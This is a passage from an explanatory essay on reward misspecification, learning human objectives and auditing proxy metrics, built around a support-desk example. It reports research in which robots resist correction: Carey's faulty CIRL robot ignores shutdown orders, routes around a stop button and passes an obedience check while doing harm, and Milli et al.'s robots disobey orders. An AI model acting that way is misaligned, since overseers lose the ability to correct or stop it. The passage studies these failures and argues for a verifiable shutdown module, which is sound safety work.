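A similar argument explains why estimates of accuracy on unlabelled data depend on assumptions, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* shows. Suppose the support desk has a classifier that reads a closed ticket and predicts whether the problem was solved. It was trained on labelled tickets about old products and now classifies 1,000 unlabelled tickets about a new one. Its predictions could all be right or all be wrong. The old labels, the new tickets and the predictions are identical in both cases, so any method of estimating accuracy must give the same answer in both. An estimate of 90% would be 10 points off if the predictions are all right and 90 points off if they are all wrong, and even the safest estimate, 50%, would be 50 points off either way.

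The case where every prediction is wrong may seem far-fetched, but ruling it out requires an assumption. A common shortcut is to use the classifier's average confidence as the estimate of accuracy. This assumes that confidence still matches accuracy on the new product, so that, for example, predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

The desk could also assume that the relation between a ticket's text and its outcome hasn't changed. If every kind of new ticket also occurred among the old ones, the desk could then estimate its current accuracy by measuring accuracy on each kind of old ticket and weighting the results by how common each kind is now. This doesn't work for new tickets that are unlike any of the old ones, because nobody has observed the relation for them. The assumption may also be false, as it would be if people swapped the words "cat" and "dog", and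 only new labels would reveal this.

### What it costs to add assumptions, situations or models

None of these proofs rules out a system learning about people with additional help. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest adding *normative assumptions* about what people want, or what counts as rational, that nobody can deduce from observation alone. They point out that people regularly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and often agree. People must therefore already share such assumptions, and a system could perhaps use them.

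Behaviour alone can't confirm these assumptions, and a false one can make a system confidently wrong, as happened with the rational model of Alice. The shared judgements are also less stable than they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that the order of survey questions can change how people report their own values.

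A developer could instead estimate the planner from tasks with known goals. The desk might ask Maya to close as many practice tickets as possible, record her mistakes, and assume that she makes similar ones in her ordinary work. Skalse and Abate report that an earlier study found significant practical difficulties with learning the planner and the reward in separate steps.

Another possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds an excellent hand and decides to stay in the game. She may want to win money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want her opponent to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be judging from his confident manner that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same action. If she were a computer program, we could tell from its code whether it calculated her chances from the cards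 or from the opponent's behaviour. But it is difficult to establish that a quantity inside a program or a brain represents what we label it as.

Steinhardt prefers to judge a model by its predictions across many different situations, including ones that haven't occurred. This would help with the 99 days of work, because a person who wanted the goal would take a shortcut to it if offered one, while a person who enjoyed the work would ignore the shortcut. But somebody has to create these situations, and Steinhardt acknowledges that it is unclear how to train a model on situations nobody has observed. One commenter on his essay, who works on causal inference, doesn't see how this avoids misspecification, because predicting an unobserved situation also requires a correctly specified model. Varied situations also can't distinguish between the explanations of Maya in the table, which make the same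 predictions in every situation.

Another commenter expected a capable learner to find the parabola and wanted it to keep widening its models of people in the same way. It would probably discover hyperbolic discounting, since Alice's behaviour contradicts the simpler model. But it has a reason to look for a new model only when the data contradict the old one. Widening the hypothesis space can also create ambiguity. Behaviour determines how the reward ranks policies if the system considers only noisily rational people, but determines nothing about the reward if the system considers every possible planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. The wider space is more likely to contain the truth but gives the system less basis for choosing it. A capable researcher would respond by interviewing people or running experiments, which provide outside data.

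### Information that would separate the hypotheses

Each pair of hypotheses below needs a different kind of added information.

| Hypotheses that fit the same data | Information that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Customers were satisfied, or gave up | Answers from a random sample of customers with closed tickets |
| Maya seeks a reward, or avoids it | Her behaviour on tasks with known goals, if she plans the same way elsewhere |
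| Maya wants problems solved, or unsolved | Her choices between actions with different chances of success, if she values a solution equally in each case |
| A person enjoys dull work, or wants what it leads to | Whether the person takes a shortcut |
| Bob values smoking, or is addicted | His judgement after careful reflection, if that is a good guide to his values |
| A classifier is right about new tickets, or wrong | Correct labels for a random sample of those tickets |

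Even the added information needs interpretation in Bob's case. Steinhardt and Evans mention proposals to rely on the choices people make after thinking for a long time, consulting experts or trying out the options. These choices are still behaviour, and treating them as more trustworthy than Bob's daily habit is a normative assumption.

The support desk's problem is much easier because the customers know whether they gave up. Of the 920 customers whose tickets closed in time, 300 (about 33%) still have their problem. If the desk phoned ten of the 920 at random and all ten answered honestly, there would be only about a 2% chance that none of them reported an unsolved problem.

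## Corrections and demonstrations as evidence against the objective

People who work with a system often react to its mistakes before anyone surveys customers. Support staff might rewrite an assistant's reply, or someone at home might push a robot's arm away from a glass. These reactions are outside data because their errors come from the person, not from the system's objective. But the system has to interpret them with its own model, and most methods treat each reaction as evidence for one of the objectives already in that model. For a reaction to count as evidence against all of those objectives, the system also has to measure how well its best explanation fits the reaction.

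### Inferring the objective and the confidence together

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed such a measure for robots and called it *situational confidence*. Their robot carries a cup from a shelf to a kitchen table, past a laptop. It can represent three aims: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from the laptop. A candidate objective θ is a list of three weights, one for each aim, and the cost of a path is the weighted sum of how badly it does on each. The robot assumes that people demonstrate cheaper paths more often:

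P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path under θ).

This is the noisily rational model with costs in place of values. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues treat it as a second unknown. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every combination of objective and confidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each demonstration:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(path | θ, β) × old b(θ, β).

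In a smaller, invented version of this example, a person can demonstrate only three paths. The low path stays close to the table but passes over the laptop, the high path avoids the laptop, and a detour neither stays close to the table nor avoids the laptop. The robot considers only two objectives, staying close to the table and avoiding the laptop. Under each, a path has a cost of 0 if it meets the objective and 1 if it doesn't.

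| Demonstration | Objective | Probability at β = 0 | At β = 1 | At β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low path | Stay close to the table | 33% | 58% | 91% |
| Low path | Avoid the laptop | 33% | 21% | 5% |
| Detour | Stay close to the table | 33% | 21% | 5% |
| Detour | Avoid the laptop | 33% | 21% | 5% |

If the person takes the low path, the best explanation is that they want the cup close to the table and are good at showing it. The detour is most probable at β = 0 under both objectives. After five detours, a robot that started with equal probabilities would assign a 91% probability to β = 0. Perhaps the person is steering the cup away from their own body, an aim the robot can't represent.

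The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every θ. A single θ with a high β prevents the flag, because it counts as an explanation of the demonstrations. A robot with a fixed β could not apply this rule. After five detours it would still assign the two objectives equal probability, as it would with no demonstrations, so it could not distinguish uncertainty about which objective is correct from evidence that neither is.

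The rule works only if θ has a fixed length. Doubling the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so without a restriction the same behaviour could have a high or low β. Bobu and colleagues therefore require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. The size of β still depends on the units of the features, and they suggest choosing ε using a few simulated demonstrations. For their robot, they considered 19 versions of θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Since nobody can list every possible path, they approximated the full set with 1,500 sampled ones.

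### Twelve people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm from a shelf to a table while it held a cup of coffee. The robot had the same three aims throughout, but the instructions to the participants varied.

When participants had to protect the laptop, a goal the robot could represent, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct objective. The other two came too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 lowered the most probable β to about 1, from 100 for a single good demonstration, but the robot still identified the correct objective. When participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot could not represent, its belief spread over all the objectives at the lowest values of β. Combining these demonstrations made the robot even more certain that β was low.

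The researchers then changed the person's position so that some paths away from the body also led away from the laptop. From those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This was wrong, but the flag rule would not have flagged it. Other participants kept the cup away from their bodies but moved it close to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. With all 12 combined, confidence was low again, though slightly higher for the laptop than for the other objectives. The robot could detect its mistake only because some people happened to choose paths on which the two aims conflicted.

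The opposite error, a false alarm, is also possible. When the participants had to keep the cup close to the table, the robot had a formula for this aim, the sum of the cup's distances from the table along the path. The best path under that formula drops straight to the table and then runs along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the objective clearly. Flagging the objective as misspecified after one demonstration could therefore have been a mistake.

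These results support the basic idea, but they come from one simple task with three features. They also measure the robot's beliefs rather than how often a flag raised at a fixed threshold would be correct.

### Pushes during a task

Bobu and colleagues first presented the method in 2018, for physical corrections alone. A robot has to respond to a push within moments, which is too little time to update the full joint belief. It therefore estimates β first, from the person's effort. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push:

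β = k / (2λ × (actual push² − smallest push²)).

Here k is the number of separate forces that make up a push, and λ is how much the robot assumes people dislike effort. Suppose the robot measures only height above the table, and a push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the arm as much as the person did. If the person used 3.2 units, the difference between the squares of the two pushes is 1.24. If they used 5 units, mostly sideways, the difference is 16, so β is about one-thirteenth as large. The sideways part of the push did not change the arm's height, which suggests that the person wanted something the robot does not measure.

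To find out which values of β suggest a missing feature, the researchers recruited 12 more people to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from a person or its tilt. They then calculated β with and without the relevant feature in the robot's feature set. On average, β was significantly higher with the feature included, but those values varied widely because some people push more efficiently than others. The researchers used the two sets of values to convert any new β into a probability that the robot's features explain the correction. They could do this because they had told each participant what to correct. A household robot would not get such labels from its owner, so somebody has to do the calibration before the robot is sold.

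The robot then learns from a push in proportion to that probability, written p:

new θ = old θ − α × p × (change in features),

where α sets the speed of learning. Ordinary methods always set p to 1.

In a user study, 12 participants used both versions in four tasks. The results did not differ significantly in the two tasks where the robot could represent the problem. In the other two, the version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the behaviour that participants were trying to teach. In one example without this estimate, a person straightens a tilted cup, but the robot can represent only its distance from the table, so it keeps changing that distance until its path oscillates. Estimating β helps the robot avoid this false learning but gives it no way to learn about tilt. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the version that estimated β, but they did not rate it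 significantly better at completing the task.

### A missing objective or a misread person

A low β can mean that the robot lacks the person's objective or that it has the wrong model of how people choose, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell which. Alice, who put off a tedious task until the last day, would have a low β even if the robot had the right objective on its list. This is a milder form of the problem that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from how they pursue it.

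A more serious limitation, in their view, is that in a large hypothesis space some objective will explain almost any single input fairly well. The robot may therefore attribute a small mismatch to noise when the correct objective is missing from the space. Only a large and varied set of inputs can rule out the wrong explanations. A richer space thus makes misspecification less likely but also harder to detect.

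The robot can also be wrong about what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. These preferences explain the purchase very well, so β would be high and the robot would not flag a problem. If the shopper buys the same packet every week, the robot will become more confident in its conclusion.

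If the person does something the robot considered impossible, the robot's assumptions must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues say it should return to a safe default behaviour. They studied harder cases with simulated people and robots in small grid worlds containing lava. In each of five classes of error, the typical loss was zero, because the mistaken belief usually led to the same plan. The average loss was much higher in one class, where the person's real options and the options the robot assumed each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was only among the assumed ones. At worst, the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

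In one example, the simulated person considers only paths that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests a finish. The robot assumes that the person also considered a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. When the person takes a long path through some lava, the robot treats this as a deliberate choice over the lava-free path and gets the person's values badly wrong.

Some errors cancel out. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. If the robot does worse by assuming the first set when the second is real, it does better by the same amount by assuming the second when the first is real. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is then zero, provided both errors are equally likely.

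### Orders that no objective explains

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that a person orders to take an action in each round. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that scores best under that estimate, even if this means disobeying. The person is noisily rational, but β has the reverse meaning in this paper. The probability of an order is proportional to exp(value/β), so a high β means that the person's orders are nearly random.

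If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the best possible robot does better than one that always obeys. But if the model lacks features that the person cares about, the robot interprets the orders using only the features it has, disobeys more often than it should, and can do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features are much less harmful because the robot still learns to outperform the person's orders, although it is more obedient than it needs to be. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

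They also propose a way to detect missing features from early orders:

1. The robot obeys every order for the first few rounds.
2. It takes each of these orders separately and checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. It almost always would, unless no objective in its space makes the ordered action the best one.
3. If it would have disobeyed too many of the orders, it concludes that its features are inadequate and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate.

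In simulations with ten initial orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing.

In the simulation, the person chose among ten actions, each with ten random features, and an action's value was a weighted sum of its features. A robot that knows only one feature can justify only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature. An order given for unrelated reasons has a 20% chance of being one of those two, so the robot would soon notice the problem. A robot with all ten features can find weights that make any action the best, so it always passes the check. A robot with only nine can do the same, so the check would not detect the missing feature. A longer list of actions would make the check stricter.

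### A check inside a faulty system

Both methods assume that the rest of the robot works. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows what can happen if it doesn't. In his game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which.

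There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for every possible θ, so no order can change the robot's decision. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the person then loses 50, which makes the expected loss from this case 2.5. Since the most anyone can gain in the game is 2, the person would do better not to use the robot.

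Giving the robot the option to shut down does not help if it weighs the order to stop against its own reward. Stopping is worth 0, and the faulty robot's expected reward for continuing is either 2 or 54, so it continues. The option helps if separate code forces the robot to stop when told to, because the person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

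Hard-coding the stop is not a complete solution either, because the faulty robot will take any available route to the risky outcome on which the stop button does not work. A large reward for stopping makes a working robot shut down too, so the person gains nothing. Carey also considers setting the reward for stopping equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight gain.

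He also objects to the check that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The person orders the good action every time. The robot records the merged action, predicts it correctly and passes the check with a perfect score. After the trial period, it always performs the bad version. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to shut down.

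The check would have caught the sign error, however. A robot with that error rates the risky action higher for both values of θ, so neither value can explain an order to take the safe one. A few such orders during the trial period would reveal the fault. An internal check can therefore find errors that put the objective in conflict with the orders, but not errors that change the record of the orders and the prediction in the same way. Similarly, a set of reward models can't reveal an error they all share.

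Anyone who builds such a check should fix its response in advance, because a system that decides whether to act on a flag will use the objective that the flag has called into question. The check should also share as little as possible with the rest of the system. If the support desk's software records refunds and store credits under one code, the assistant can give credits whenever staff order refunds and still appear to follow every order. A separate program that reads the payment records would find the difference. The desk can also test the check by giving corrections that the assistant cannot represent and seeing whether the check raises a flag.

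Carey argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. He thinks one is feasible but does not design it. The module would override the robot only when someone tells the robot to stop, so it would preserve much of the benefit that Milli and colleagues found in letting robots depart from bad orders.

### The stated objective as evidence

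A reward function that somebody writes down is also a kind of human input. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers choose rewards that work well in those situations:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training).

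In their main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is no lava and forgets to include lava in the reward. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests as one that ignores it, so the robot should treat the two rewards as equally likely. When it encounters lava, it should therefore regard its reward as unreliable there.

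The robot's next action depends on how it handles uncertainty. Suppose it can take 10 steps through three squares of lava or 14 steps around them, and each step subtracts 1 from its score. If it considers every lava weight from −10 to 10 equally likely, the average weight is 0, so the route through the lava scores −10 on average and the route around it scores −14. A robot that maximises the average score therefore walks into the lava. A cautious robot takes the longer route because the worst case is −40 through the lava and −14 around it, but this wastes four steps if the lava is harmless. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious, such as maximising the worst case for each state or for a whole path, or comparing each state with a fixed baseline.

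Simulated robots that used inverse reward design avoided the lava, even when they had to work from raw sensor readings and the designer had built no lava detector. When two sensors that had always agreed in training later disagreed, the robot headed for the target that both sensors recognised. The support desk had a similar problem when it removed the button for reopening tickets, because a closed ticket no longer meant that the customer had stopped writing.

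But inverse reward design assumes that the stated reward produced good behaviour in the situation it was designed for. The desk's reward for closing tickets was wrong from the start, so the method would treat closing tickets without solving problems as evidence of what the managers want.

A robot can also ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a shopper who adjusts a flight-booking assistant's reward until it picks the right flight in one test. Penalising layovers is enough, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can't infer how much she dislikes them, because its only evidence is which flight was best. The assistant asks her to choose between a reward that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the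 second reward shows that she would pay more to avoid flying at night.

The method chooses the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. But the simulated designers followed the assumed model of choice exactly, so these results do not show how well the method works when that model is wrong.

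In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the robot infers one common reward from all of them. This could also be a test for misspecification, because if no common reward is consistent with all the separate ones, either a feature is missing or a designer made a mistake.

### Expectations behind the reward

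Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, question whether a "true" reward always exists. In their account, a user starts with expectations about what the robot should reach or avoid, then picks a reward that would produce this behaviour if the robot and its surroundings worked as the user believes. The reward is misspecified if some plan that is optimal for the real robot violates one of these expectations.

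Suppose a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed them up. Any reward for pressing a switch that looks right to the user will make the robot press the wrong one. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no single reward that suits both the user's model and the robot's. The example depends on the reward being for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work under both models, which is a good reason to reward outcomes instead of actions where the system can observe outcomes.

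Their algorithm works backwards from the reward to the expectations. It takes the user's beliefs about the robot as given and finds the states that every optimal plan would visit under those beliefs, and those that none would. The user may want the robot to visit the former and avoid the latter, so the algorithm looks for a plan that does both in the real environment. If it can't find one, it asks about the states that cause the conflict, with questions of the form "do I need to avoid s?" and "do I need to visit s′?". It repeats this until it finds a plan, proves that none exists or runs out of states to ask about.

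At the support desk, a manager might reward closed tickets because she believes the software closes a ticket only after the customer confirms the solution. Every good plan in her model then includes a confirmation. If the real software can close tickets without one, the algorithm will still look for plans that obtain a confirmation. If no such plan exists, it will ask her whether the confirmation is necessary.

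Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. It asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the problem, and took less than four minutes. By design, its plans never broke an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but the comparison is not very informative because this version left out the Bayesian inference and could not ask questions. The answers also came from a perfectly accurate simulated user, and the algorithm knew exactly what this user believed about the robot. Real users rarely write such beliefs down, and the manager may not realise that she holds one.

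### Responding to a flag

A system that finds that it can't explain a person's input still has to decide what to do. The methods above suggest five responses.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | Somebody can answer, and a delay is harmless | The question leaves out what is missing |
| Obey without learning | The person can see what matters | The system follows mistakes and accidents |
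| Ignore the input | The input was probably an accident | The system discards evidence of a missing aim |
| Hedge | At least one candidate objective includes what matters | All the candidates omit the same thing |
| Widen the hypothesis space | Unexplained inputs form a pattern | The system needs more data and may find new ambiguities |

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction should stop and ask if it shares a task with the person, but may ignore the correction if it works nearby and is pushed only occasionally. Milli and colleagues instead recommend that a robot obey orders it can't explain. A robot should ignore a push from somebody who stumbled into its arm but obey one from somebody protecting a child it can't detect, and a low β does not distinguish these cases. Yielding to the push without changing the objective is usually safer, since the robot then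 does what the person wants now without learning anything false.

Support desk staff preferred the reply without an extra form in 160 of 200 pairs, and nothing in the desk's learned reward could account for that preference. If the system ignored such choices, it would lose its best evidence that effort matters to customers. A desk that decides not to train on them should at least keep them in a separate file for someone to read.

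Hedging would not help here, because a cautious assistant would look for replies that do well under every candidate weighting, and none of the desk's weightings includes effort. A robot using inverse reward design avoids lava only because some of its candidate rewards penalise lava. Bobu and colleagues mention another form of hedging, in which the robot gives more weight to the objectives it is most confident about, but it still chooses only among the objectives on its list.

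Questions can have the same weakness. If the assistant asks staff to choose between two of its candidate rewards, they can't mention the form. They could mention it in answer to an open question, such as why they preferred a particular reply. Language models can ask such questions, but a person or another program still has to turn the answer into something the reward can measure.

Somebody could then add the number of forms as a new feature. Under the standard assumption that β = 1, an 80% preference implies that an extra form lowers an option's value by about 1.4 units. The desk should test the wider model on new choices, because a feature added to explain the original 160 will fit them. Bobu and colleagues list widening the model as future work, and suggest that a robot could switch to a richer hypothesis space only when its confidence is low for every objective. This would save data and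 computation in ordinary use, but the designers would have to build the richer space in advance.

All five responses start when a person notices that something is wrong. Staff at the desk can object to an unnecessary form in a reply because they see it, but they can't see when a customer gives up without writing again. If the assistant asked them whether it was right to close that customer's ticket, they would probably say yes.

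## Measuring the outcome that the proxy stands for

The desk's log can't show which customers gave up, but the desk can ask customers whether their problems were solved. Their answers would show how many tickets were closed with the problem unsolved, and whether a change that increases closures also increases the number of problems solved.

### How many customers to call

Of the 920 tickets that closed in time, 300 were closed with the problem unsolved. If the desk calls 60 of these 920 customers at random and all of them answer honestly, it should find about 20 unsolved problems. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true share could be from 22% to 45%. Even that wide range is enough to show that the desk often closes tickets without solving the problem. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 250 calls.

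Detecting rare failures requires much larger samples. If a share r of cases fail, a random sample of n cases misses every failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), which is about 3/r when r is small.

| Share of cases that fail | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 33% | 8 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
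| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if an audit of 60 random calls finds no failures, the failure rate could still be almost 5%. That may be acceptable for a help desk but not for a system that sets insulin doses.

Calling customers whose tickets earned the highest rewards can find rare failures sooner, because training on a flawed reward favours outputs that the reward overrates. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tickets are serious failures, and 8 of those are among the 200 with the highest rewards. Calling customers from 60 random tickets has a 6% chance of reaching at least one failure, but choosing the 60 at random from the top 200 raises that chance to 95%.

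The desk can't calculate the overall failure rate directly from such a sample. If it also makes 60 calls among the other 9,800 tickets, each of those calls represents about 163 tickets, compared with about 3 for each call in the top group. A single failure found in those 60 calls would raise the estimated total by about 163. The random calls are still worth making, because targeted ones miss failures that don't earn high rewards.

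### People who do not answer

An emailed survey is cheaper than phoning, but the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose 40% of the 620 customers whose problems were solved reply, but only 10% of the 300 who gave up. The desk receives 278 replies, and 89% of them report a solved problem, although the true figure is 67%. Sending more surveys would reduce the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

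Without assumptions about the 642 people who didn't reply, the survey shows only that the true figure is between 27% and 97%. The desk could phone 60 of them at random. If they all answered, about 25 would report an unsolved problem, and combining their answers with the survey would bring the estimate back to about 67%.

Some people, such as customers who stopped writing after a few bad experiences, aren't in the list of tickets. To reach them, the desk has to sample from its list of customers. Online platforms have a similar problem. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), short experiments can include too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test.

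### Irregular heartbeats and deaths

An audit measures how often the proxy is wrong now, but it doesn't show what will happen if the desk pushes the proxy higher. Medical researchers face the same problem whenever they use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement such as tumour size that stands in for a slower outcome such as survival.

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Given this mechanism, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes, it was reasonable to expect that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients received one of these drugs, either encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped this comparison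 after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, but they also caused deadly rhythm disturbances. A second trial of another drug also ended early because of excess deaths.

Patients with more extra beats may well die more often, but doctors could not have discovered this danger from that correlation, because it does not show what happens when a drug removes the beats.

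In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate needs beyond correlation. His definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, requires that a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for its effect on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
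2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

CAST failed the fourth criterion, since the count of extra beats did not capture the drugs' other effects on the heart.

The support desk could make the same mistake with thank-you messages. Suppose 500 of its 1,000 customers write back to thank the assistant, and calls show that the assistant solved the problems of 90% of these customers but only 34% of the rest. The desk then adds a one-click "thanks" button to every reply and changes nothing else, and a random 300 of the customers who would have stayed silent click it.

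| | Customers who give thanks | Solved among them | Solved among the rest | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the button | 500 | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| After the button | 800 | 69% | 34% | 62% |

Thanks are still correlated with solutions, but getting more thanks did not produce more solutions. The drop from 90% to 69% violates the fourth criterion, and the desk can detect it only because it made calls both before and after adding the button.

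A proxy can also mislead when the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) shows that an unmeasured common cause of the proxy and the outcome is enough to violate the fourth criterion. At the desk, easy tickets get fast replies and good solutions, so speed looks more useful than it is. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such a common cause can also produce the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

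Prentice's criteria are hard to satisfy. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* describes the definition as sound but impractical for most trials. A surrogate can also meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. This is especially a problem for learning systems, because training tries many policies and each one is in effect a new treatment. A proxy that was reliable for last year's assistant may fail for a version that has learned to raise the proxy without improving the outcome.

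### Predicting an outcome that arrives late

Some outcomes take too long to measure directly. If the desk wants to know whether better support makes customers renew a yearly contract, it may have replaced the assistant several times before the answer arrives. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome:

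1. Take older records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measurements. Its prediction is the *surrogate index*.
2. Run an experiment with the new treatment and collect only the early measurements.
3. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

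The method needs three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random once the analyst accounts for people's recorded characteristics, which a properly randomised experiment guarantees. The early measurements must satisfy Prentice's fourth criterion. The relation between the early measurements and the outcome must also be the same in the old records as in the experiment.

For the thanks button, the index would be 0.90 for a customer who gives thanks and 0.34 for one who doesn't. The button raises the share of customers who give thanks by 30 percentage points, so the method would predict that the share of problems solved rises by 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168, or almost 17 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. Athey and colleagues point out that the fourth criterion has no testable implications in this set-up, because neither data set contains the treatment, the early measurements and the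 outcome together.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four sites. They set aside the late outcomes from one site, Riverside, and built the index from the other three. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index closely estimated the long-term effect on employment at Riverside, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The early measurements included employment itself, which probably helped. Because one application can't establish that the assumption holds elsewhere, they suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

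*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) made a similar check against 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But a policy optimised directly for revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, so a measure that helps predict an outcome can still be a poor target.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

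A company that has run many experiments can check which proxies moved together with the outcome when it changed something. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 experiments on an industrial recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy as

quality = r / √(1 + noise/spread).

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The noise is the variance of the measurement error in the new experiment, and the spread is the variance of the true effect on the proxy across experiments.

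The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose repeat visits have r = 0.9 and a noise-to-spread ratio of 8, while clicks have r = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.56. The quality is 0.30 for visits and 0.40 for clicks, so clicks are the better proxy. With 100 times as many users, the noise falls by a factor of 100, and visits become the better proxy, with a quality of 0.87 compared with 0.50 for clicks. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends the idea by combining the proxy with the true outcome, and gives the proxy more weight when past effects on the two were more closely related.

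Correlating the measured effects directly would exaggerate r. Each experiment measures the proxy and the outcome on the same users, so if the treated group happens to contain more enthusiastic people, both go up. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true correlation was 0.2, but the chosen noise levels imply a measured correlation of about 0.53. The researchers estimate the noise within each experiment and remove it. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating the problem by shuffling users randomly between the groups. The treatment then has no effect, yet strong relations between the measures still appear across experiments.

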